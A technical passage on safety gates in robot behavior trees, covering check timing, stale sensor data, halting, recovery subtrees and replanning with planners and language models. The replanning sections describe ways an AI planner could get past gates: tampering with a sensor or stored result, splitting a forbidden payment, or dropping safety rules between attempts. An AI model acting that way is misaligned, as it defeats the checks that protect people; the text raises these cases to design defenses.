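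### Checking once or on every tick

Behavior tree software often tests a condition only when an action starts. *Behavior trees*, from the robot software company Intrinsic, says that a node's condition applies when the program selects the node. Guards in the Unity game engine work the same way by default, according to Unity's *Observer abort mechanics*, but an option called "Self" keeps testing the condition while the branch runs.

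BehaviorTree.CPP supports both one-time and repeated checks. Its source file, ROS's *tree_node.cpp*, tests the attributes `_failureIf`, `_successIf` and `_skipIf` only before a node starts, so a safety rule written as `_failureIf` cannot stop an action that has already begun. It tests `_while` before the start and again on each tick the node receives, and it halts the node if the condition has become false.

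The street crossing shows how much can change after that. The delivery robot needs 5 s to cross, and a car at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) covers 70 m in that time, so "Road clear?" should mean that no car is within 70 m. In the earlier example, the check passed and a car turned into the street two seconds later. If that car is 40 m away, it reaches the robot's path in just under 3 s, but the robot needs another 3 s to get across. The signal may also turn red during the crossing, or a wheel may slip so that the crossing takes 8 s and 70 m is no longer enough.

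Repeating the check on every tick detects the car within 0.1 s, but using the same 70 m rule each time can stop the robot in the road unnecessarily. With 1.4 m to go, the robot needs only one more second, and the rule would stop it for a car 60 m away that is no threat. A better rule for continuing compares the car's distance with how far the car can travel in the time the robot still needs. That threshold starts at 70 m, falls to 42 m when the robot is 2.8 m from the starting curb, and reaches zero at the far side. A gate on a long action may therefore need one rule for starting and another for continuing.

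A single check is enough when the action finishes before anything relevant can change. A database write is nearly instantaneous, so a gate only needs to test it immediately beforehand. For longer actions, engineers can reduce the computation spent on repeated checks by choosing the order of the rules. One false rule is enough to block an action, and Colledanchise and Ögren advise testing first the preconditions most likely to fail. If two rules fail equally often, it makes sense to start with the one that takes less computation, such as reading the battery level before running a vision model.

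### Missing and stale data

These calculations all assume that the gate has a recent reading. Without one, the gate can either block the action (failing closed) or allow it (failing open). Nav2's monitor fails closed by stopping the robot if a sensor delivers no new data for a set time, 2 s by default. Setting this time to 0.0 turns the protection off.

At 10 m/s, the example vehicle would travel 20 m in two seconds on old data, which is more than its 13 m threshold. Nav2's sample configuration allows only 0.2 s for the laser scanner, but the vehicle would still travel 2 m in that time, and the engineer should add that distance to the threshold. The monitor can correct an old scan for the robot's own movement since the scan, but not for a pedestrian's.

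It is harder to notice when a stored result is out of date. In an example from Intrinsic's documentation, a condition passes if the score of an object's estimated position is above 0.75. The condition reads the score from shared memory, where the score stays until the robot estimates the position again or a new run begins, so the condition can still pass a minute after someone has moved the object. A safer gate also tests the age of the result, for example by requiring a score that is above 0.75 and less than half a second old.

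Unlike Nav2, the system in *Reason Less, Verify More* lets a command through if the gate's own code crashes, so that bugs in the gate don't cause false blocks. It also records the error. This may be reasonable for a reversible command, but it is a poor choice for a harmful and irreversible one, because an input strange enough to crash the gate is probably one that nobody tested.

Missing information can also make a situation appear safe. Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before the crash, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep the record when an object is reclassified. Nav2's monitor, by default, treats unknown areas on maps of a robot's surroundings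 as obstacles.

Engineers should write safety rules that pass only on positive evidence. The rule "No obstacle detected within 13 m" passes even when the scanner's lens is covered and it keeps sending empty scans on time. These scans contain no points, so they don't trigger Nav2's four-point rule, and they are new, so they don't trigger the timeout either. The rule "The scanner has measured 13 m of free space" would fail in this situation.

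Blocking on missing data is the right default for an action that hasn't started. It is less clearly right for one already under way, since a delivery robot that loses its camera halfway across the street is in danger whether it stops or continues. The "Unknown" status that Biggar and colleagues proposed would at least let the tree treat a lost camera differently from an approaching car. The robot could wait at the curb for the next image, but in the road it needs a planned way to reach safety.

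## Stopping an action or switching to a recovery behavior

If a gate fails before an action starts, the tree only has to withhold the tick. If it fails while the action is running, the system has to interrupt the action and do something else instead. Interrupting takes time, and for a robot in the middle of a road, stopping may be the wrong response.

### From the failed gate to the brakes

Suppose the delivery robot is crossing the street, its root ticks 20 times a second, and a car turns in just after a tick. The next tick reaches the gate 0.05 s later. The gate is now false, so it returns Failure without ticking "Cross the street". Because that action was running and did not receive a tick, the tree halts it by calling a cleanup routine that the action's programmer wrote. The routine might cancel the route that the action sent to the motors. The fallback above then ticks its next child.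 If that child returns Running, the whole tree returns Running, just as it did before the car appeared, so a monitoring program that reads only the root's status cannot detect that a gate has failed.

An interruptible action in BehaviorTree.CPP has three functions. According to the documentation hosted by ROS, `onStart` runs on the first tick, `onRunning` on later ticks, and `onHalted` when the tree interrupts the action. In the library's ROS source code, halting also resets the action's status, so the action begins again from `onStart` if the gate later passes. If `onStart` was written to assume that the robot is at the curb, that assumption will be false when the action restarts halfway across the street.

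The motors usually have their own control program, which does not stop as soon as the action stops receiving ticks. *Handling Concurrency in Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise and Natale, 2021) describes a way to make the program depend on the ticks. Each tick leaves a token for the motor program, which uses one token per control step and stops when it finds none. Only one token can be stored at a time, so unused tokens cannot pile up. The motor program cannot stop in the middle of a step. The paper recommends steps of about 0.1 s and 20 ticks a second, because with slower ticks the motors would run out of tokens during normal driving.

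Even at these rates, the robot can drive on for 0.2 s after the car appears, covering 28 cm at 1.4 m/s before it begins to brake. The last tick before the car appears leaves a token. If the motor program has just begun a step, it finishes that step 0.1 s later and uses the old token to take another, although the gate has already failed. A halt routine that removes the leftover token cuts the worst case to about 0.15 s.

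Some actions cannot stop partway. MoveIt Pro, PickNik's commercial package for robot arms, supplies a ready-made class for actions that take a long time. According to the *moveit_pro::behaviors::AsyncBehaviorBase Class Reference*, the class's default halt function does nothing, so a halt waits until the action has finished. During the wait the tree sends no ticks, so it checks no other gates and starts no recovery. PickNik's own action for executing an arm trajectory replaces this default, but an engineer who writes a new action has to remember to do the same. Even a proper halt function may have to wait briefly if the halt comes just after the start, because it cannot cancel the command until the motion controller has accepted it.

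If nothing can interrupt an action, the gate at the start has to cover the whole action, including dangers that have not yet appeared. Engineers can make this easier by dividing the action into parts and putting a gate before each one. On a street with a traffic island, for example, the robot could cross to the island first and then cross the other half.

Engineers may also want the old action to keep running during a switch. In a GitHub discussion, a developer working on ROS 2's navigation software explained that when a new destination replaces the old one, the driving action should continue so that the robot changes course smoothly.

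### Interrupting gates in BehaviorTree.CPP

BehaviorTree.CPP's `_while` attribute is the only one of its four preconditions that can interrupt a running action. It works even under a plain `Sequence`, which doesn't re-check earlier children, because the rule belongs to the action itself. But an engineer who uses it as a safety gate can run into trouble with what happens next:

```
Sequence
    Cross the street    _while: road clear
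    Open the lid
```

The robot is supposed to cross the road and then open its lid so that the customer can take the parcel. When it is halfway across, a car appears and the library halts the crossing action. In the library's source code, hosted by ROS, the action then returns Skipped, a status that textbook trees don't have, instead of Failure. In *sequence_node.cpp*, a sequence that receives Skipped goes on to its next child, so the robot stops in the road and opens its lid. If the lid opens properly, the sequence returns Success, because it returns Skipped only when every child was skipped.

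The library also lets engineers attach short scripts to a node, such as one that raises an alarm. When the action is halted, a script under `_onHalted` runs, but one under `_onFailure` does not, because the action hasn't returned Failure.

An ordinary condition avoids the problem:

```
Sequence
    ReactiveSequence
        Road clear?
        Cross the street
    Open the lid
```

When the car appears, "Road clear?" returns Failure, the inner sequence passes it up, and the outer sequence also fails without opening the lid.

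A condition in a reactive sequence has to return its answer immediately. ROS's *BT::ReactiveSequence Class Reference* allows at most one child that takes longer than a tick. *A Behavior Tree-inspired programming language for autonomous agents* (Biggar and Shames, 2024) explains why, using what it calls the progress problem. Suppose "Road clear?" runs a vision model for 0.3 s and returns Running in the meantime. When it succeeds, the crossing action starts. On the next tick, the sequence goes back to "Road clear?", which starts a new 0.3 s run, and the tree cancels the crossing. The robot moves for only one tick between runs, so it can't get across in any reasonable way. The vision model should run continuously outside the tree, and the condition should read the latest result and check how old it is. The library can throw an exception when a reactive sequence has two slow children running,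 but this check is off in the listed default.

### Aborts in game engines

Game developers can choose when a condition interrupts a branch. In Unreal Engine, made by Epic Games, the tree is event-driven, and the recommended way to write a condition is as a decorator on the branch it controls. Epic's example is a cat that hisses and then pounces on a mouse. If the mouse escapes into its hole during the hiss, the cat should give up at once, so the designer puts "Mouse Can Be Pounced On?" on the whole sequence and sets an option called "Observer Aborts" to "Self". *Behavior Tree Tutorial*, a post on the Unreal Engine forum, explains the four settings:

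| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| None | The engine checks the condition only on the way into the branch |
| Self | The engine aborts the branch when its condition stops holding |
| Lower Priority | The engine aborts a lower-priority branch when this branch's condition starts to hold |
| Both | The engine does both |

A safety gate on a long action needs the abort setting "Self". A recovery branch that must interrupt the ordinary task needs "Lower Priority" and must be placed to the left of that task. With "None", a change in the condition doesn't interrupt the running action, so the cat would keep hissing even when the floor is empty.

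The same option can have different effects in another engine. In Unreal, an aborted branch behaves much as if it had failed, so a fallback higher up can try something else. In Unity, the parent of the interrupted branch restarts from its first child and still counts as running, according to Unity's *Observer abort in Behavior*. A fallback higher up therefore receives no failure and doesn't switch to its recovery. A Unity observer can also interrupt only branches under its own parent, so one observer deep in the tree cannot serve as a global gate. Because Unity checks these conditions once per frame, a chain of instantaneous tasks can finish within a frame even if the first task makes the condition false.

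CRYENGINE, another game engine, has a "Condition gate" whose single child runs only if the gate is "open" (CRYENGINE's *[Node] Conditions*).

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping an action can leave the robot in danger even when the interruption works perfectly. Say the delivery robot is 4 m across the 7 m street when a car appears 4 s away. If the robot stands still, it will be in the lane when the car arrives. At 1.4 m/s, finishing the crossing takes 3 / 1.4 = 2.1 s, which leaves 1.9 s to spare. Going back takes 4 / 1.4 = 2.9 s plus the time to reverse direction, which leaves at most 1.1 s.

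The car is 56 m away and approaching at 14 m/s. A gate that requires 70 m of clear road throughout the crossing would fail and stop the robot partway across, where stopping is most dangerous. The rule that counts only the time the robot still needs to finish crossing requires 30 m, so the robot continues.

The best response depends on where the robot is. If it has gone only 1 m when the same car appears, it needs 4.3 s to finish crossing, which is too long, but only 0.7 s to get back. In the middle of the street, either curb is 2.5 s away, so if a car appears 2 s away, the robot cannot get off the road in time. Only the gate at the curb can prevent this. Before the robot sets off, the gate must check that cars will be visible from at least 2.5 s away during the whole crossing, which is 35 m at 14 m/s. Allowing 0.2 s for the system to respond increases the distance to 38 m. If a parked van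 limits the view to 25 m, the robot should cross somewhere else, even when no car is in sight.

Blocking an action protects people only where doing nothing is safe. A fixed-wing drone falls if it stops moving forward. Colledanchise and Ögren give a drone a sequence whose first child guarantees an altitude above 1,000 ft and whose second child performs the mission. When the drone drops too low, the first child makes it climb and returns Running, so the sequence doesn't tick the mission during the climb. Similarly, if a robot arm is holding a heavy part, a halt routine that cuts the power may drop the part on someone.

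### How a fallback leads to a recovery

A recovery subtree is a part of the tree that runs when a gate fails and tries to bring the system back to a safe or useful state. The usual way to reach it is a fallback, with the ordinary task on the left and the recoveries to its right:

```
Fallback
    On the far side?         (condition)
    Cross the street         gate: may start, or may continue
    Go back to the curb      gate: in the road ∧ time to get back ∧ clear behind
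    Wait                     gate: at the curb
    Stand still, flash lights, call an operator
```

When the robot is 1 m into the road and the car is 4 s away, the gate on crossing fails, the fallback ticks "Go back to the curb", and the robot gets back more than 3 s before the car arrives. On later ticks the robot is no longer in the road, so the fallback reaches "Wait".

Engineers normally order recoveries from mild to drastic, so that the robot gives up as little of its task as possible. A mild recovery might be to slow down or take a second camera image, and a drastic one might be to shut down and wait for a person. A recovery only has to get the robot into a position from which the action to its left works, and the fallback then returns to that action on its own. In an example from Colledanchise and Ögren, a humanoid robot tries to walk home. If it cannot walk because it is sitting,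 it stands up, and if it cannot stand up because it is lying down, it sits up first.

A fixed order suits the humanoid because each posture leaves only one sensible move, but it suits the street less well because finishing is better on one side of the road and going back is better on the other. Colledanchise and Ögren discuss the same difficulty with a game character, a burglar who escapes from the police if possible and otherwise fights, although the better choice depends on whether he has a car or a weapon. They describe a fallback that compares the expected usefulness of its children, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tries the highest first. There is no settled method for calculating that number for a subtree containing many actions. For a handful of recoveries, it is simpler to write gates that exclude the wrong ones, as "time to get back" does in the street example. If no listed recovery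 covers the situation, the system may need to generate a new plan.

#### Gates on the recoveries

A recovery is also a movement, and it happens when something has already gone wrong. The robot backing toward the curb may hit a pedestrian who has stepped into the road behind it. The mid-block crossing that sent the robot in front of a van was a recovery intended for roadworks, and it had no gate of its own.

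The gates on recoveries should not all depend on the same sensor. If the robot's only camera stops working while the robot is in the road, the "Road clear?" and "clear behind" checks both fail. A rear bumper switch or a short-range ultrasonic sensor would let the robot at least creep backward.

Shared causes also limit how much protection a long list of recoveries gives. For independent attempts, Colledanchise and Ögren calculate the chance that a fallback succeeds as

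```
P = 1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2) … (1 − Pn)
```

where P1 to Pn are the chances of success of its children. Three recoveries that each work 80% of the time would together work 99.2% of the time. But if a dead motor causes one emergency in ten, and all three recoveries involve driving, the total cannot exceed 90%.

Recovery behaviors also need a time limit. If the robot's wheels spin on ice while it tries to go back, the action keeps returning Running, and the fallback never reaches the next child. Unreal Engine's "Time Limit" decorator stops a branch after a set number of seconds and makes it fail. Epic Games notes that the timer resets every time the node gains focus, so a branch that keeps losing and regaining control may never reach its limit.

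#### When every recovery fails

If all the children of the root fallback fail, the tree returns Failure and no action runs. What the robot does then depends on its motor program. In Colledanchise and Natale's arrangement, the motors stop when the tokens run out, but a motor program that keeps following its last command would keep the robot moving.

The last child of the fallback should therefore be an ungated action that needs as little working equipment as possible. In the street example, the robot stands still, flashes its lights and calls an operator. A car may still hit it, but a driver can more easily avoid a stationary robot with flashing lights than one that moves unpredictably.

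### Switching back and forth

When a tree includes recoveries, a measurement that hovers around a gate's threshold makes the system alternate between two actions, often in opposite directions, which engineers call chattering. Colledanchise and Ögren show that chattering is to be expected even without noise where both actions push the system toward the boundary between them. Their drone would chatter if its mission required it to fly low. The mission would take the drone down to 1,000 ft, the safety subtree would take it back up, and the mission would take over again almost at once. At 20 ticks a second, the drone could change direction up to 20 times a second. This kind of chattering doesn't happen if either action moves the system away from the boundary.

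A recovery behavior generally moves the system back toward the region where the task can run. If the task then moves it out again, the system will chatter, switching repeatedly between the two, unless the engineer prevents this. One way is to set separate thresholds for stopping and restarting the task, as with the robot that charges its battery to 100% before resuming.

Another solution is a waiting period. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) considers a system that switches between a learned controller, which may run only if the condition "Risk OK" holds, and one that reduces risk. The paper replaces this condition with "Risk OK, and Risk OK for *T* seconds". The safer controller still takes over on the next tick when the risk becomes too high, but the learned controller regains control only after the risk has been OK for *T* seconds. It then starts from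 a better position. The wait makes the system more cautious without slowing its response to danger, unlike the rule that an alarm must last for three checks before the vehicle stops. The tree needs a timer to track the wait.

Biggar and Shames solve this problem in the programming language they propose, which borrows ideas from behavior trees but not their nodes. Its `monitor` operation runs a task while checking whether something more urgent needs doing. In their version of the battery example, a low charge interrupts the task, but a small rise afterward cannot interrupt the recharging. If the recovery moves the robot, the engineer still has to give it a gate, because a recovery that always finishes could make the robot hit someone.

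Biggar and colleagues (2020) solved the battery problem by building a small state machine into the tree to switch the robot in and out of a recharging state. They preferred this to a hidden variable such as "currently recharging", because a reader of the tree cannot reason about such a variable as a fact about the environment.

Unreal Engine's "Cooldown" decorator locks a branch for a set number of seconds. Placing it on the ordinary task prevents that task from resuming too soon, but using it on a recovery behavior would be dangerous because the robot might need that recovery again before the lock expires.

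None of these timers or thresholds prevents chattering caused by checking conditions in the wrong order. Iovino and colleagues describe a robot that has to place a cube at a delivery point, which requires it to be there with the cube in its hand. If the tree checks the location first, the robot drives to the delivery point, finds that it has no cube and sets off to get one. As soon as it leaves, the location check fails and the tree sends it back, and this repeats indefinitely. The solution is to check for the cube first, so that the checks follow the order of the robot's steps.

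### Stopping one of several parallel branches

A gate inside a parallel node may stop just one of the node's branches, which is sometimes what the engineer wants. For example, if the delivery robot drives and flashes its lights in parallel, a gate that stops the wheels should leave the lights flashing.

In other cases, the branches depend on each other. Colledanchise and Natale (2021) describe a robot that opens a door by pulling it with its arm while its base rolls backward out of the way. If a person stands behind the robot and a gate stops the base, the arm keeps pulling the door into the robot. In another example, an arm pushes a piston into an engine cylinder while a second action keeps the piston straight. If only the second action stops, the piston hits the edge of the cylinder.

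A recovery elsewhere in the tree does not necessarily solve this:

```
Fallback
    Parallel (both must succeed)
        Roll backward    gate: clear behind
        Pull the door
    Let go of the door
```

When the gate fails, the parallel node returns Failure and the fallback ticks "Let go of the door". But in the standard pseudocode, a parallel node ticks all its children before it determines its status, so it still ticks "Pull the door" each time, and the robot gets commands both to pull the door and to let go of it. The engineer can prevent this by moving the gate above the parallel node, so that a gate failure stops ticks from reaching either branch. Nav2's `PipelineSequence` node re-ticks earlier children while a later one runs and halts all of them if any child fails.

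Colledanchise and Natale offer finer control, in which each branch reports its progress from 0 to 1. A decorator withholds ticks from the branch that is ahead until the others catch up. In the door example, the arm's progress rises by 0.015 on each step and the base's by 0.01, and the leading branch waits at barriers spaced 0.1 apart. If a gate stops the base at 0.35, the arm stops at about 0.4. The door is then slightly too far open but has not reached the robot. In simulations with 10,000 runs for each setting, more barriers kept the branches' progress closer together.

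However, the decorator returns Running while it holds a branch back. If the base can never move again, the arm waits forever, and the tree still appears to be working. A time limit on the parallel node turns the wait into a failure that a recovery behavior can handle.

Parallel branches can also conflict over the same part of the robot, often because one of them starts a recovery. In Colledanchise and Natale's example, a robot follows a person and keeps its head turned toward them, while in a parallel branch the navigation software moves the head to look for landmarks whenever the robot gets lost. They solve this with another decorator, which lets a branch run only if the parts it needs are free and can raise the branch's priority the longer it waits. That is reasonable for two ordinary actions, but an emergency response should not have to wait. Where one action must always take priority,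 Colledanchise and Natale recommend a sequence or a fallback instead.

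## Making a new plan after a gate fails

An engineer had to plan each of the recoveries described so far in advance. In a situation that nobody foresaw, a tree with only these recoveries can only stop the robot and call an operator. Some systems instead use a planning algorithm or a language model to extend or rewrite the tree while the robot works. The safety gates then have to hold for branches that no engineer has checked.

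### Growing a tree backward from its goal

*Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren, 2016) introduced an algorithm now known as PA-BT (planning and acting using behavior trees). The engineer supplies a list of actions, each with its preconditions and effects. The algorithm runs the tree until the tree returns Failure, then replaces a failed condition with a subtree. The subtree tests the condition again and, if it is still false, runs an action that should make it true.

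Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm has to put a cube on a marked goal area. Its tree starts as a single condition, "Cube on goal?", which fails. Placing the cube has the right effect, but requires the robot to be near the goal with the cube in its hand. The first expansion therefore gives:

```
Fallback
    Cube on goal?            (condition)
    Sequence
        Cube in hand?        (condition)
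        Near the goal?       (condition)
        Place the cube       (action)
```

On the next tick "Cube in hand?" fails, and the algorithm expands it in the same way:

```
Fallback
    Cube on goal?
    Sequence
        Fallback
            Cube in hand?
            Sequence
                Near the cube?
                Hand empty?
                Pick up the cube
        Near the goal?
        Place the cube
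```

Two more expansions add actions for driving to the cube and to the goal. The robot starts moving as soon as the tree contains an action whose preconditions hold, even if the plan is incomplete. If the cube later slips out of the gripper, "Cube in hand?" fails and the robot picks it up again without replanning.

Sometimes a new subtree has to run before an old one. In the textbook version of the example, a sphere blocks the only path while the robot is carrying the cube. The algorithm adds a subtree that removes the sphere, but that subtree requires an empty hand, which conflicts with holding the cube. The algorithm therefore moves the new subtree to the left, so that it runs earlier. The robot puts the cube down, moves the sphere aside and picks the cube up again. If somebody else moves the sphere first, the robot skips that step.

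### A safety subtree that the planner cannot change

Colledanchise and Ögren have people identify the few catastrophic outcomes in advance and write a safety subtree by hand before planning starts. One of their examples is a robot that has to stop when its motors overheat:

```
Sequence
    Fallback
        Motors cool, no cooling break under way?   (condition)
        Cool down the motors                       (action)
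    The mission                                    (the planner may extend this)
```

As with the drone's altitude check, the mission receives no ticks while the motors are cooling, no matter how many branches the planner has added to it. In a simulation with a battery check in the same position in the tree, the robot stopped driving toward an obstacle, recharged, and then finished its task.

This works only if the implementation restricts PA-BT in two ways. When the algorithm moves a new subtree to the left to resolve a conflict, it must not move that subtree past the safety subtree. It must also never expand a safety condition. If the cooling action fails, the whole tree returns Failure, and the search for failed conditions will find the one about the motors. Without the second restriction, the planner would then try any action that lists cool motors as an effect, perhaps including one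 that resets the temperature sensor.

### Achieving a condition or tampering with it

When a task condition fails, the planner should search for actions that satisfy it. If the gripper is empty, for example, the planner should find a way to fill it. A safety gate is different because some ways of making it pass defeat its purpose. Suppose the delivery robot may cross the street only when its camera shows no approaching car. The gate will pass if the robot waits for the traffic to clear, but also if it turns the camera toward the sidewalk. A planner that uses only the listed effects of each action cannot distinguish between these two actions.

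A gate that requires positive evidence, such as a recent image of the whole road, would prevent the camera trick, but the planner may have other ways to interfere with a sensor or a stored result. It is safer for engineers to list the permitted responses to each failed gate, such as waiting or driving to a spot with a better view, and restrict the planner to them.

In the cube example, a blocked path is a reason to move the obstacle. But if the obstacle is a person, "Path free?" is a safety gate, and a planner with a "push object" action must not use it on them.

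Even a permitted response can disable a gate. Suppose the robot can ask a traffic signal for a green light by radio, and the planner expands "Signal green?" in the usual way:

```
Sequence
    Fallback
        Signal green?              (condition)
        Request a green light      (action)
    Cross the street               (action)
```

The signal is red, so the fallback ticks the request. Sending a radio message takes almost no time, so the action returns Success, the fallback does too, and the robot starts crossing on red. On every later tick, ten times a second, the robot sends the request again and keeps crossing. PA-BT assumes that an action's effect holds once the action returns Success. The request should therefore return Running until the light changes, and the crossing action should keep its own gate in case the request is written to return Success too early.

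### Choosing actions by active inference

Pezzato, Hernández Corbato and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution*, keep the tree fixed and choose actions online. Some leaves of their trees, which they call prior nodes, specify a desired state, such as "holding the product", instead of an action. The robot then selects an action by active inference, a method from neuroscience. It predicts the outcome of each action and calculates a score called expected free energy, where lower is better. In their robot's model, which treats sensor readings as exact, the score for one step reduces to

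```
G = Σ o × (ln o − C)
```

where o is the predicted probability of an outcome and C is the strength of the robot's preference for it. Suppose the robot is certain that it isn't at its destination, prefers being there with C = 1, and has a 90% chance of getting there if it drives. Driving scores 0.9 × (ln 0.9 − 1) + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −1.23. Staying put scores 0, so the robot drives.

If the chosen action has an unmet precondition, the robot adds that precondition to its desired states with a weight of 2, sets the action aside and chooses again. In a simulated shop, a robot arrives at a table with a product and finds a box in the way. It needs an empty hand to push the box, but the tree has set holding the product as a desired state. The empty hand has the higher weight, so the robot puts the product on its own tray, pushes the box away, picks up the product and places it on the table.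 Pezzato and colleagues needed 6 nodes for this tree and estimate that a conventional one would need 27.

For safety, they put a battery check at the left of a sequence, where it overrides whatever the online method has chosen. A safety gate must not be one of an action's preconditions here, because the robot would then try to make the gate true and give that goal twice the weight of its actual task.

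Pezzato and colleagues argue that PA-BT cannot provide explicit safety guarantees in specific parts of a tree, because the planner builds the whole tree from the goal. The overheating example shows that a global gate is possible, but their objection is stronger for local gates, since an engineer cannot put a check in a branch that doesn't exist yet. Attaching a gate to each risky action in the planner's list avoids this problem, as long as the planner cannot treat the gate as a goal.

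### Asking a language model for a new branch

PA-BT can combine only actions whose preconditions and effects someone has written down. A language model can also work from a description in plain language, but its repair is not guaranteed to succeed.

The prompt in *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach* (2026) includes the overall task, the subtasks already finished, the tree that failed, and the permitted actions, conditions and objects. *BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) records the failed node's stack trace and a snapshot of the tree's shared memory. Such details seem to help, since *BT-Agent*'s success rate fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on model size, when its developers cut the failure feedback to the skill's name and status.

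After a gate failure, a useful message would include the rule that was not met, the measurement and the limit, for example "crossing blocked: car at 40 m, 70 m required". If the message is only "crossing failed", the model may well suggest crossing somewhere else in front of the same car. But exact limits can also help a model get around a gate. For example, an agent that learns that payments above $1,000 are forbidden might propose two payments of $600.

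Systems differ in what they let the model change. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), the model can arrange the robot's existing skills and set their parameters, but it cannot alter the skills or bypass the robot's own check of the finished tree. In *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model can suggest missing preconditions or additional skills, though an additional skill may need its own gate.

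#### While the robot waits

A language model is too slow to replan for a robot in the middle of a road. Izzo and colleagues' small model took about 6 to 12 s to generate a tree on an older consumer graphics card. Salfity and colleagues measured 50 to 70 s with the commercial model Sonnet 4.6, including the time to look up the robot's skills, and 5 to 10 s in preliminary tests that needed no lookup. The delivery robot crosses the whole road in 5 s, and a car at 14 m/s travels 84 m in 6 s.

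The robot should therefore reach a safe state, such as standing at the curb, by using a recovery that an engineer wrote in advance, and only then request a new plan. The request should run in the background while an action such as "Wait for plan" returns Running, so that the tree keeps ticking and checking its other gates. The new plan may be out of date when it arrives, so its gates have to pass on current data, even if the model planned from older data.

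### Tests of trees that change while running

*LLM-HBT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to repair the behavior trees of robot teams. When a condition fails, the model receives the condition, its preconditions and postconditions, and what the robot can observe. The robot replaces the failed condition with a new subtree. If it lacks the necessary skill, a central program assigns the job to another robot.

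The system completed all 60 simulated tasks, 20 in each of three settings. Monte Carlo tree search, a conventional search method, completed 19 of 20 with a single four-legged robot, 11 when a drone was added, and 8 when a robot arm was added as well. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the tree's ability to grow until some sequence of actions works. The search method was limited to 500 simulations per decision, so part of the difference may come from how long each method could keep trying. In a café, an arm and a wheeled-legged robot delivered a bottle to the counter in all ten trials.

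Izzo and colleagues generate a new subtree only if the fallbacks and retries already in the tree have failed. Their model succeeded on 44 of 52 simulated tasks without error handling. Checking each tree before the run and regenerating subtrees during it raised the number to 47, and one correction was nearly always enough. The extra successes were all on easy and medium tasks, and the model still succeeded on 12 of the 16 hard ones. The test didn't separate the effects of the two measures, so regeneration may account for fewer than three of the extra successes.

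Repair was less successful in *VLCP* (2026), where a model rewrites a robot arm's control code after seeing that an attempt has failed. The arm recovered from 27.3% of its failures, while a version that never looked at the scene again recovered from none. Re-planning does not give the robot extra time to finish.

Both tree-repair studies counted completed tasks, whether or not they were completed safely. By that measure, a robot that crossed a road on a red light would still succeed if it reached the other side.

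### Plans that repeat, never end or lose their gates

A planner may keep proposing an action that the gate has just blocked. Pezzato and colleagues' method sets the action aside for one round of choices, but it is available again on the next tick. They suggest making an action less likely after repeated failures. A gated system could store each blocked proposal and reject identical ones until the relevant measurements change. *BT-Agent* has an optional watchdog that ends a run after repeated failures of the same kind.

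Re-planning can also continue forever even if every proposal is new. Colledanchise and Ögren cite a proof that PA-BT expands a tree only a finite number of times, and the algorithm avoids one kind of loop by never expanding the same condition again. But a tree that has stopped growing can still run forever, for example if a person keeps putting the sphere back in the path and the robot keeps removing it. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode issues a warning if no action can fix a condition, but it has no step that removes the condition from the queue, so a program that followed it literally would query the model about that condition again.

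Sometimes no safe plan exists, and the model should report this. Salfity and colleagues gave two models ten requests that were beyond the robot's abilities, in simulation and on a physical robot. The models refused five to seven of them. For most of the others, they built a valid tree for a similar task, such as driving to a place and waiting there instead of calling the elevator. After a gate failure, a substitute like this could be as dangerous as the mid-block crossing.

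A new tree may also lack the old tree's gates. Izzo and colleagues and Salfity and colleagues check a new tree's syntax and whether the robot has the listed skills. If "Road clear?" is an ordinary node, a tree that omits it still passes these checks. Gates inside the skills, as in *BT-Agent*, remain however the tree is rearranged. Otherwise the system should search the new tree for ungated risky actions before running it. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that can test a broader rule, for example that the robot never crosses unless the road is clear.

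Rules can disappear between attempts even when the tree does not cause this. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model checks each plan before a robot arm carries it out. If the plan fails, the model revises the list of rules that apply and returns the list to the planner. It may add missing rules, but it may also remove ones it classifies as irrelevant. It then checks the next plan against the revised list, so a second plan can pass because a rule was removed.

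### Why retries need a limit

No gate catches everything, so each unsafe proposal has some chance of getting through. If a gate misses a share m of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

```
P = 1 − (1 − m)^n
```

With m = 5% and five unsafe tries, this is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The benefit of retrying shrinks much faster than the risk. Suppose that, when a safe plan exists, each try has a 60% chance of finding it:

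| Tries allowed | Safe plan exists: planner finds it | No safe plan exists: an unsafe one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 14% |
| 5 | 99% | 23% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% |

Going from five tries to ten gains about one percentage point on tasks that have a safe solution and adds 17 points of risk on tasks that don't. Tasks that use up many tries are disproportionately those without a safe solution, because the planner usually solves the others early.

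The errors may not be independent. If the planner repeats the same proposal and the gate always returns the same result for the same input, the risk stays at 5% no matter how many times the planner tries. A planner that uses each rejection to adjust its next proposal may get an unsafe proposal past the gate sooner than the formula predicts.

Salfity and colleagues allowed five retries, a number they call arbitrary, to produce a valid tree before the robot moved. Wu and colleagues stop after three failed inspections and call a human. The textbook's "max-N-tries" decorator sets a similar limit inside a tree by letting its child fail N times and then returning Failure without ticking the child again. But if the planner replaces the subtree that contains the decorator, the count restarts at zero. The system should keep the count outside the tree and reset it only when the task is finished or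 a person has looked at the problem.

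## What can be proved about a gated tree

Testing estimates how often a gate fails in conditions like those of the test. A proof covers every possible run, but only in a mathematical model of the system. Some proofs about behavior trees concern motion, such as a proof that a robot never drives off a ledge. Others concern the tree's logic, such as a proof that a tick never reaches a risky action while that action's check is false.

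### Safety as a region the system never enters

A proof about motion starts from the system's state, a list of numbers such as position, speed and battery charge. At each tick, the tree and the laws of motion together turn the current state into the next one. The engineer marks a forbidden region O, such as all positions beyond the ledge or all states with an empty battery, and a region I of allowed starting states. In the textbook by Colledanchise and Ögren, a tree is safe with respect to O and I if

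```
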